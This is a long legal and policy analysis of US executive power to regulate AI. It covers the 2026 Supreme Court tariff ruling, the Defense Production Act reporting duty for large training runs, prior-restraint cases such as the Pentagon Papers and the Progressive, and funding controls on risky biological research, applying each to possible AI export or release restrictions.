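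In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still learn from the agency's view, and Congress may still leave a choice to the agency, within limits that judges enforce. Ambiguity no longer gives an agency an advantage in an ordinary case, and it can defeat the agency in a major one. Gorsuch wrote in the tariff case that *Chevron* and the major questions doctrine had often conflicted in the same disputes, and that the conflict ended when *Chevron* was overruled.

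*Loper Bright* may be less useful to someone challenging an export order on an AI model. The decision interpreted the APA, whose chapter on judicial review does not cover most export controls. A challenger left with only an ultra vires claim would first have to persuade the judge to look for the best reading of the statute.

### The tariffs

In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). He set the drug-trafficking tariffs at 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. He set the trade-deficit tariffs at 10 percent or more on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent within months. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued.

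IEEPA lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The government relied entirely on those two words, which are 16 words apart in a long list of powers, because it conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that the decision affirmed a lower court's ruling against both sets of tariffs. The suit that gave the case its name failed because the two companies behind it should have sued in the Court of International Trade.

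All six justices in the majority agreed that the text of IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" imports, does not authorize tariffs. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Hundreds of federal provisions let an agency "regulate" something, and the government could not identify one where that word included a power to tax. IEEPA also uses the same verb for exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. When Congress does let presidents set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and adds limits, such as a maximum of 15 percent for 150 days. Justice Elena Kagan noted that IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 possible actions, and that none of the 98 besides regulating imports raises revenue.

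Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, replied that presidents had used tariffs to regulate imports for most of American history. In 1971 President Richard Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports, and his lawyers defended it under IEEPA's predecessor, which used the same phrase. A specialist appeals court upheld the tariff two years before Congress repeated the phrase in IEEPA. Kavanaugh also thought the majority's result absurd, because a President could now block every import from China but could not impose even a one-dollar tariff on any of them. This argument resembles Breyer's point about quarantines and failed for a similar reason. The majority saw imposing a tariff and banning imports as different kinds of power, so it did not matter that a tariff was milder.

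The history is Kavanaugh's best argument, but it is weak. Nixon originally cited other statutes for his tariff, and his lawyers turned to the Trading with the Enemy Act, IEEPA's predecessor, only after importers sued. No president before Trump used IEEPA to impose a tariff in the nearly fifty years after Congress passed it, although presidents often used it for other purposes.

The majority declined to say what else "regulate" allows, so most of IEEPA remains intact. The statute's verbs include "prevent" and "prohibit", so using it to stop foreigners from buying access to an AI model would fit the text much better than Trump's tariffs did. The President would still have to deal with the exemption for informational materials.

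### Two routes to six votes

The six justices "fractured sharply" over whether they needed the major questions doctrine, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett applied it, noting the government's claims that the tariffs would cut deficits by $4 trillion and had supported international deals worth up to $15 trillion. By comparison, the student loan program that the Court rejected in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) would have cancelled $430 billion of debt.

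Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. She considered context and how Congress usually delegates power. Gorsuch replied that she was in effect applying the major questions doctrine, which Kagan denied. Jackson added that the committee reports on IEEPA and its predecessor settled the matter because they described a power to freeze and control foreign property.

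Gorsuch and Barrett agreed on the result but disagreed about what the major questions doctrine is. Barrett had earlier compared Congress to a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and asks her to make sure the children have fun. Most people would say that a two-day trip to an amusement park goes beyond that instruction, even though it is fun. Barrett sees the doctrine as this kind of common sense, which helps a judge find the most natural meaning of a law. Gorsuch thinks the children plainly would have fun, but that the trip is unauthorized because someone acting for another person needs express permission for anything extraordinary. He sees the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress and can override even the natural reading of a statute. An agency with a good textual argument but no explicit grant of authority would therefore have a better chance with Barrett.

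### Does an emergency help?

The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, since Congress writes them broadly to cover what it cannot predict. Roberts rejected this. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), he pointed out that the justices had turned down a similar argument in the student loan case and suggested that courts should be skeptical when a President relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the one President Carter declared over the Iranian hostages. Congress needs enough votes to override a veto to end one against the President's wishes.

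Gorsuch worried about what later presidents could do, because the government had accepted that its reading would let a President declare a climate emergency and put tariffs on gasoline-powered cars. Kagan argued that under that reading, any President could also escape the limits in the tariff laws by identifying a foreign threat. Kavanaugh answered that emergency laws are meant to let the President act quickly and that IEEPA has its own limits. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and he must report to Congress. But presidents have kept emergencies in force for decades by renewing them.

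Only two justices joined this part of Roberts's opinion, but its rejection of an emergency exception is fairly secure because a majority had already rejected one in the student loan case.

### Does national security help?

The argument for a national security exception is less settled. Kavanaugh made it in a 2025 concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about fees that pay for subsidized telephone and internet service. The doctrine presumes that Congress keeps major decisions for itself, but he wrote that in national security and foreign policy, Congress usually means to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility". The case was domestic and its outcome did not depend on this argument, and no other justice joined his concurrence.

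Two other justices joined his dissent in the tariff case. He wrote that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to foreign affairs, including foreign trade, and that judges in such cases should read the statute as written. He relied partly on *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 decision that upheld a ban on arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, then at war with each other. Thomas went further in a separate dissent. He argued that trading with foreigners was a privilege when the Constitution was written, so Congress may hand its power over foreign commerce to the President without the limits that apply to laws on life, liberty or property.

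Roberts accepted that the President has some foreign affairs powers of his own and that Congress may give him more. But the power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress alone, and Roberts would not expect Congress to give it up in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

Gorsuch argued that the doctrine may apply with less force where the President has constitutional power over the same subject, as he does over the conduct of a war. It applies normally if all his power comes from Congress, even if he is using that power to influence foreign governments. Gorsuch thought this explained the Iran settlement case, where the Court had relied partly on the President's own power to make agreements with other countries. He also noted that the statute in *Curtiss-Wright* covered one class of goods and two countries then at war, and required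 the President to find that a ban might help restore peace. He thought a broader exception would cover far too much. Climate change and the pandemic were both international problems, so such an exception might have changed the outcome of several cases that created the doctrine. Kavanaugh objected that judges would find it chaotic to work out where the President's own powers begin.

Neither side had a majority. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett refused the exception for tariffs, though Barrett's separate opinion did not discuss it. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would apply it to foreign affairs in general. Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson did not use the doctrine, so they had no reason to rule on exceptions to it.

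An export order on an AI model falls within this disagreement. Kavanaugh would probably read the export statute without any presumption against the government, even if the order also affected Americans. Gorsuch would ask whether the President has any power of his own over selling software access to foreigners. He would likely say no, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. The government could also argue that the order is too small to raise a major question. That argument is plausible for an order that stops two products for eighteen days, but much less plausible for a rule requiring a license for every frontier model.

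### What made the difference

Courts tended to reject a stretched reading when:

- The statute's own list pointed to something else. Fumigation is unlike an eviction ban, and freezing property is unlike a tax.
- Officials had held the power for decades without using it this way, and the new use was far larger than any earlier one.
- The government could name no limit except the official's own judgment.
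- The subject normally belonged to someone else, as landlord and tenant law belongs to the states and taxation to Congress.
- Congress had dealt with the same subject in narrower terms, as it did in the tariff laws and in its own expired ban on evictions.
- The defense relied on a harsher power that the official already had, such as a quarantine or an embargo.

They were more willing to accept one when:

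- The action served the purpose that Congress had named, as the health-worker rule served the safety of patients.
- The official had a long record of similar but smaller rules.
- The rule was a condition on federal money that the recipients had chosen to take.
- The President had some constitutional power of his own over the subject, as in the hostage settlement.

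## The 2023 duty to report large training runs under the Defense Production Act

In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, a Korean War statute, to require AI developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Congress had passed no law that required such reports. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as Biden's authority, and its part on reporting cites the DPA.

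The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A company had to report its current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, and how it protected both from attack. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity. The order did not let Commerce stop a training run or block a release.

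### Which training runs counted

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication or an addition. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

A developer can estimate the total before training begins. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter, or weight, and each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). Two of the six come from running the model on the token and four from working out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data, the calculation is:

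6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

This run falls short of the threshold. With a trillion parameters and the same data, the total would double to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the developer would have to report it. The developer of a much smaller biological model, with 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, would also have to report. Training it would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just over the threshold for biological models but only about 0.1 percent of the general threshold.

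The reporting threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would take about twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for a model. Training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity, and at 40 percent the same work would take about a month. The government would therefore usually learn about the hardware well before its owner could finish a reportable model.

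### What the survey power was for

Commerce relied on section 705 of the DPA, which lets the President obtain information from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration of" the act (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The other main parts of the act let the President put government orders ahead of private ones and pay companies to expand production, which he can hardly do well without knowing what factories can make. Section 705 also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A company that willfully refuses to answer a request under the section commits a crime.

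Within Commerce, BIS normally uses this power to send questionnaires to companies in one industry. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement of a survey typical in scale and purpose. The Pentagon and BIS would ask about 500 manufacturing entities which costs, delays and qualification requirements were holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3-D printing, in defense production. Officials can use such a snapshot of an industry to decide where to spend money.

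### The quarterly rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran a pilot survey of AI developers in early 2024. On September 11 it published a draft of a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which it placed among its existing rules on industrial surveys.

The draft would have required any "covered U.S. person" who had crossed a threshold, or planned to within six months, to file a notice every quarter. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the training threshold as 10^26 operations, the same as in Biden's order. For clusters, BIS kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters with slower networking.

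After a company gave notice, BIS would send it questions to answer within 30 days. The answers would cover development work, cybersecurity and red-team results, including tests of whether a model could assist in cyberattacks, according to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024). BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

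BIS justified the draft by saying that defense manufacturers use these models, for instance to make military equipment more accurate or to help cybersecurity software detect attacks. It argued that the government therefore needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether foreign adversaries could steal them, and whether defense companies would be able to get them.

### Did section 705 reach this far?

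The most obvious objection to the draft rule is that it used a power to conduct one-time surveys to create a permanent duty. BIS could have pointed out that the statute never limits the President to a single survey. Section 705 lets him act by regulation, require reports and make companies keep records, all of which suits a continuing duty. Past practice supports the objection, because BIS had mostly used the power for studies that ended. The pandemic and tariff cases show that courts become suspicious when an official finds a much larger use for an old power. But requiring quarterly reports from 15 companies is a modest step beyond sending a questionnaire to 500.

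A harder objection is that BIS was arguably collecting information to supervise AI safety, a task the DPA does not mention. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the act, and in 2023 the government was not using the act to order AI models or to pay for their production. The six-month forecasts and red-team results support the objection, since a regulator would want the same information before deciding whether to restrict a model.

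BIS's reply depends on the meaning of "national defense", which also limits the President's other powers under the act, as the Mercatus Center points out. The statutory definition includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", a phrase Congress added in 2003. A model that could help someone attack a power grid plausibly falls within that definition. The President may also need to study an industry before deciding whether to use his other powers on it, so the lack of any order for AI models in 2023 does not settle the matter.

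This reply is hard to limit, because almost any important technology affects critical infrastructure somehow. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. His complaint also applies to demands for information. If BIS may demand safety tests because a product could endanger infrastructure, it could also demand them from makers of cars or medical devices.

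Some parts of the rule fit the act better than others. Questions about computing clusters resemble an ordinary survey of industrial capacity, and questions about the theft of model weights concern the security of something the military may need. Red-team results fit less well when they deal only with what an ordinary user might do with a chatbot. A court could have upheld most of the rule and struck down some of the questions.

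A challenger could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, but probably without much success. The rule would have imposed paperwork on a few very large companies, with a far smaller economic effect than a nationwide eviction ban or a tariff on every trading partner. The challenger's better argument would have been that red-team reports were a first step toward licensing, but judges might still have preferred to wait until the government tried to require licenses.

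A developer challenging the final rule could have got into court more easily than the companies affected by the June 2026 export order. The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking chapter and has its own requirement for public comment, but it leaves the APA's chapter on judicial review in place. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have looked for the best reading of section 705, though the words "in his discretion" in that section would still have helped the government.

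### Foreign customers of cloud providers

A reporting duty based on the DPA could miss a foreign developer that rented American computing power. Biden's order dealt with this separately under IEEPA, relying on an emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* (White House, 2023) that the order took "additional steps" to deal with this emergency.

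Commerce proposed the cloud rule in January 2024. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. President Trump had ordered Commerce to propose the identity checks in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term.

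IEEPA suits this proposal better than section 705 suits the quarterly reports. It expressly lets the President require records and reports about transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on tariffs would not obviously affect a reporting duty, because a report is not a tax. But a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without also asking American customers for identification, and IEEPA gives the President no general power over purely domestic business. Obama had also declared his emergency because of hackers, and most foreign companies that train a large model are not hackers. Commerce partly addressed this mismatch by limiting the reports to models with potential for malicious use.

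### Why no court ruled

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, through an order that cancelled many of Biden's directives. Neither Commerce proposal had become a final rule by then. Courts generally review only final agency action, so a company that objected to the quarterly reports could challenge only the order itself and the requests in BIS's pilot survey. The developers concerned also had little reason to challenge the requirement, since several had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks.

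The revocation did not change section 705, so another President could restore the duty with a new order and leave BIS to finish the rule. The revocation also left Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, though Trump did not restore the duty to report.

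### Three short renewals

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress had done at least 53 times by August 2026. The act lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived it in November and extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025 the annual defense bill extended it again, to September 30, 2026.

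Trump signed the latest extension on September 2 as part of a spending bill, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The DPA provision, which also appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changes only the expiration date, from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The renewals provide little evidence of whether Congress accepts Biden's reading of section 705, because Trump had revoked the reporting duty before the first of them and Congress had no current practice to approve or reject.

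A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, is before the House. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, and it would extend the law to September 2031. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, still a trivial sum for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. It would also bar the President from using the law's information-gathering power to collect sensitive personal information, and create a subcommittee of officials to study how AI and other technologies affect national defense. The President could put government orders ahead of private ones only in a declared emergency or disaster. That change could matter to AI companies, since the Pentagon threatened in 2026 to use the DPA against Anthropic. But the bill does not address whether developers can be made to report training runs or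 safety tests. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed the same five-year extension with no other changes.

Temporary government funding also runs out on the December 11 deadline, so the DPA's renewal may depend on a wider year-end deal. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another short funding bill with a few narrow extensions as a likely outcome. If the DPA lapses again, the government's power to demand information will be in doubt. Section 705 provides that the President keeps that power for two years after the act ends, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) does not list Section 705 among the few sections exempt from the expiry date.

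## Stopping dangerous publications and research without a licensing statute

Biden's reporting duty would have let the government learn about a dangerous model but given it no way to stop the release. American officials have had the same problem with dangerous publications and research, because no general statute requires authors or scientists to get a license first. Officials have instead asked courts to forbid publication and refused to fund the research.

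### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing a classified government history of American decisions on Vietnam, and the *Washington Post* soon followed. The Nixon administration asked federal courts to stop both newspapers. Such an order is a prior restraint, which stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. The government's lawyers cited no statute and relied instead on the President's power over foreign affairs and his command of the armed forces. They argued that he was entitled to an injunction whenever he could convince a court that a story threatened "grave and irreparable" injury.

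In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. A short unsigned opinion held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint, but did not explain what would have met it. Each of the six justices in the majority also wrote separately. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have rejected any injunction against publishing news. Justices Byron White and Thurgood Marshall gave more weight to what Congress had refused to do.

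White was confident that publication would damage the public interest, but he still voted for the newspapers, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". While writing the Espionage Act in 1917, Congress removed a clause that would have let the President ban the publication of defense information in wartime. The members who opposed that clause still expected prosecutors to charge any editor who printed troop movements. White concluded that Congress had considered leaks and chosen criminal penalties over injunctions. He cited the steel seizure case, in which Frankfurter had drawn a similar conclusion from the vote of 1947. White also objected that the documents would stay secret even after a ruling, so a decision that they were too dangerous to print would give other judges little guidance.

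Marshall thought the main issue was whether courts or Congress make the law, and he hardly discussed free speech. A court enforces an injunction by punishing people who disobey it, so an injunction here would have let judges punish conduct that Congress had declined to prohibit. Marshall pointed to two refusals, the one in 1917 and another in 1957, when Congress rejected a government commission's proposal to make it a crime to disclose secret documents. He reasoned that the government could prosecute the newspapers if a criminal statute already covered them, and that if none did, Congress had deliberately chosen not to make their conduct a crime.

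Neither proposal that Congress rejected would have granted quite the power the government claimed in 1971. The 1917 clause would have let the President ban publication by proclamation, and the 1957 proposal would have created a new crime. Congress did not vote in either year on whether a judge could stop a publication after hearing evidence. White's argument is the stronger of the two because he relied mainly on the statutes Congress did pass.

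Justice Potter Stewart, joined by White, set out the test that the government used in its next case. He would allow an injunction only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Stewart believed the administration was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would meet this test. Justice William Brennan was stricter and wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He complained that the government had argued throughout that publication "could" or "might" cause harm.

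### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to EBSCO, Morland wanted to show that anyone with a basic understanding of science could work out the secret. The managing editor asked the Department of Energy to check the draft's technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

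This time the government had a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless officials have declassified it. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out that information could fall within this definition even if nobody had leaked it or stamped it secret. The act makes it a crime to disclose restricted data with reason to believe this will injure the United States or help a foreign country. It also lets the government ask a court for an injunction, which no statute had done in the Pentagon Papers case.

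Judge Robert Warren blocked the article temporarily on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes heavy industry and skilled scientists. But Warren (1979) wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that the article contained essential concepts he could not find in public sources, and that it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the weapon, about 26 years after the first successful American test.

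Warren based much of his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously damage free speech, but the mistake could be corrected later. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he might help bring about a nuclear war. He also thought readers could debate nuclear secrecy without the technical details. He compared the article to a wartime report of troop movements. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government could stop such reports.

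Warren called the statute the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case. The statute gave the government a right to sue, and it answered Marshall's objection because Congress had already decided that this kind of information was dangerous. But it could not override the First Amendment, so Warren still had to decide whether the danger was great enough to justify stopping publication.

Warren added that he would have issued the injunction even without a statute, because the article met Stewart's test. This part of the ruling is weak, because he did not need it and it does not fit his own findings. A country that read the article would still have had to find the scientists, build the factories and make the weapon, so the harm was neither certain nor immediate. In effect, he let the size of a possible disaster make up for its uncertainty, which may be sensible for hydrogen bombs but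 is a looser test than Stewart's.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret information was already public. Officials had declassified two weapons reports by mistake, and both had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Warren refused. He held that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had seen them. He found recent newspaper and magazine articles too vague to matter.

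In September, a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb's design by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer. The government dropped its case a day later. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that Energy Department officials suspected sympathetic scientists at government laboratories of helping the writers. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and the magazine published Morland's article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so Warren's opinion is the preliminary decision of a single trial judge.

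### An injunction against a model release

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that the government believes could help people attack power grids. AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so if a court treated the release as speech, the government would have to rely on the weak part of Warren's ruling.

The government would also need very good evidence. Safety tests usually show that a model makes some kind of attack easier or more likely, and Brennan rejected this sort of argument about what "could" or "might" happen. The government would have a stronger case if it could show that the model already breaks into the control systems of working power plants and that nobody has a fix. A judge might then order a delay of a few weeks while the operators repaired their systems.

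The judge would also ask whether a narrower order would work. The Energy Department wanted to remove only the technical passages from Morland's article. A developer that offers a model over a network can similarly block dangerous requests and answer the rest. Such blocking is much harder once the weights are public, because users can often remove the safeguards with a little further training.

The government's best answer to the free speech problem is that a working model is a product. Morland's readers would have had to build the bomb themselves, while a model can write the attack code for its user and even run it. Governments ban dangerous machines without meeting the test for banning a magazine article. How persuasive this is depends on what the developer releases:

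- **Access over a network.** The product argument is strongest here, because the customer is buying a service and never receives the model itself. Users might still object. Some scholars argue that the First Amendment protects a model's answers at least because users have a right to receive them, as an article introduced in the Journal of Free Speech Law (2026) notes.
- **Published weights.** The argument is less certain. Weights run like software, but researchers also study them and build on them, and the answer depends partly on whether courts treat computer code as speech.
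- **A paper on how to train the model.** This is a publication, and the product argument does not apply.

Even if the government persuades a court that a model is a product, it still needs the authority to stop the release. Truman lost the steel seizure case even though steel is a product. Marshall's reasoning would also weigh against the government, because he objected to courts and presidents making law together, whatever the subject. The developer could not point to a clear refusal by Congress like the one in 1917, but the government would still be asking a judge to forbid something that no statute forbids.

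An injunction might work better on an unreleased model than it did on the hydrogen bomb article in one respect, because outsiders would find the model harder to reproduce. Morland had worked largely from public sources, so other people could do the same. An unreleased model exists only on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders cannot reconstruct it from public sources. The injunction would lose most of its value once a competitor released an equally capable model, especially if the competitor was abroad. The government would also have to know about the model in time, as it did with Morland's article because the editors had sent it to the government.

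### The recombinant DNA guidelines

During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned that recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, might one day lead to a similar conflict over publication. By then the government already controlled much of that research through its grants.

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments, and the following year scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and set containment levels for the others.

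The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound scientists who took NIH money, and NIH later extended them to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received its funding for such work. Companies using their own money did not have to comply. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have covered private companies, but passed none. Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, partly because an accident would have made a law much more likely. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city.

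NIH left most of the checking to a committee at each institution. This system failed in 1980, when Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his grants, but only after he had treated the patients.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and ferrets catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped fund both projects. In December a federal advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work.

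The recommendation was not binding, but the editors voluntarily held the papers while governments and scientists argued about them. Flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause ended up lasting about a year. In March 2012, the board reversed its recommendation after seeing revised versions of the papers. The vote was unanimous on Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within months. Only the Dutch government claimed the power to stop either paper, and it made Fouchier get an export license before he sent his to *Science*.

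The US government responded in 2012 with a policy that told agencies to review their own research on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2014 it required institutions that took federal money for life sciences research to review all their work on the same pathogens and toxins, including privately funded projects, or risk losing federal money. The institutions did most of the reviewing themselves. Neither policy covered private laboratories with no federal funding.

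### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments. These experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities, and the pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The government also asked scientists who already had grants or private funding to stop. NIH could identify the affected projects among its own grants, and later let some of them resume, but it had no similar way to check on private laboratories.

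The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework based on White House guidance from January of that year. NIH or another funding agency in the department would identify a proposal that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus, and a department panel would review it before the agency funded it. The framework did not cover privately funded work, and it depended on the funding agency to notice the risk. In its first several years, the panel reviewed only a handful of projects.

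NIH attached a reporting condition to a grant to EcoHealth Alliance instead of sending the grant to the panel for review. EcoHealth, a nonprofit, passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which mice infected with an altered bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this. In January 2025, long after the experiment had ended, the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

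### The order of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics asked why the suspension covered tuberculosis research.

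The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed on July 20, 2026. It bars federal funding for research with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more contagious or reviving an extinct one, if serious harm to society could result. Earlier policies mostly required a review. The new policy applies to every organism that can cause harm, whereas the 2012 and 2014 policies used a list. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy might be too loose or too strict in practice.

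The policy covers scientists and institutions that receive federal life sciences money, as well as the agencies that provide it. A university with federal grants must also report dangerous experiments that someone else funds, though the policy only "strongly" encourages it to stop them. The policy gives laboratories with no federal funding similar encouragement and warns that ignoring it may affect their chances of getting grants or contracts later. These laboratories must still obey the separate federal rules on listed pathogens, which rest on a statute and apply regardless of who funds the work. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require "additional statutory action".

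The checks are much tougher than before. Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal is dangerous, and a single federal board reviews the doubtful cases. Each year the board may also audit up to 25 percent of the declarations that say a proposal is not dangerous. A scientist whose funded project turns out to be dangerous must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) adds that a false declaration could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act. That law lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf, so a laboratory's own staff have a financial reason to report a false declaration.

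These checks needed time to set up. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the starting date. That matches the 120 days one part of the policy gives agencies to write guidance, though another part gives them 180. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review board are in place.

### Research money and AI models

Research grants would give the government little control over frontier models, because private investors and the developers' own revenue pay for nearly all of the models' development. A five-year ban on federal grants is a severe penalty for a university biologist, who may not have a career without them, but losing a research grant would hardly affect a developer that can raise billions of dollars elsewhere. Government contracts are a larger source of pressure, though a company can turn those down as well.

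The rule that covers a whole institution would be more useful. If the government copied it for AI, a company that accepted government money for one project would have to review all its models for dangerous abilities, including those it had funded itself. The audits would also transfer fairly well, since officials could repeat a developer's tests on some of the models it had declared safe. They would first have to define a dangerous model clearly enough for a developer to know when its declaration was false, and biologists still disagree about the equivalent definition in their field after more than a decade.

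The voluntary restraint over H5N1 would be harder to repeat with AI. Fouchier and Kawaoka needed a journal to publish their work, so a few editors could hold it back while the debate continued. An AI developer can publish its own model in an afternoon. Flu researchers were also a small group who depended on many of the same funders, while AI developers may lose customers to each other if they wait.

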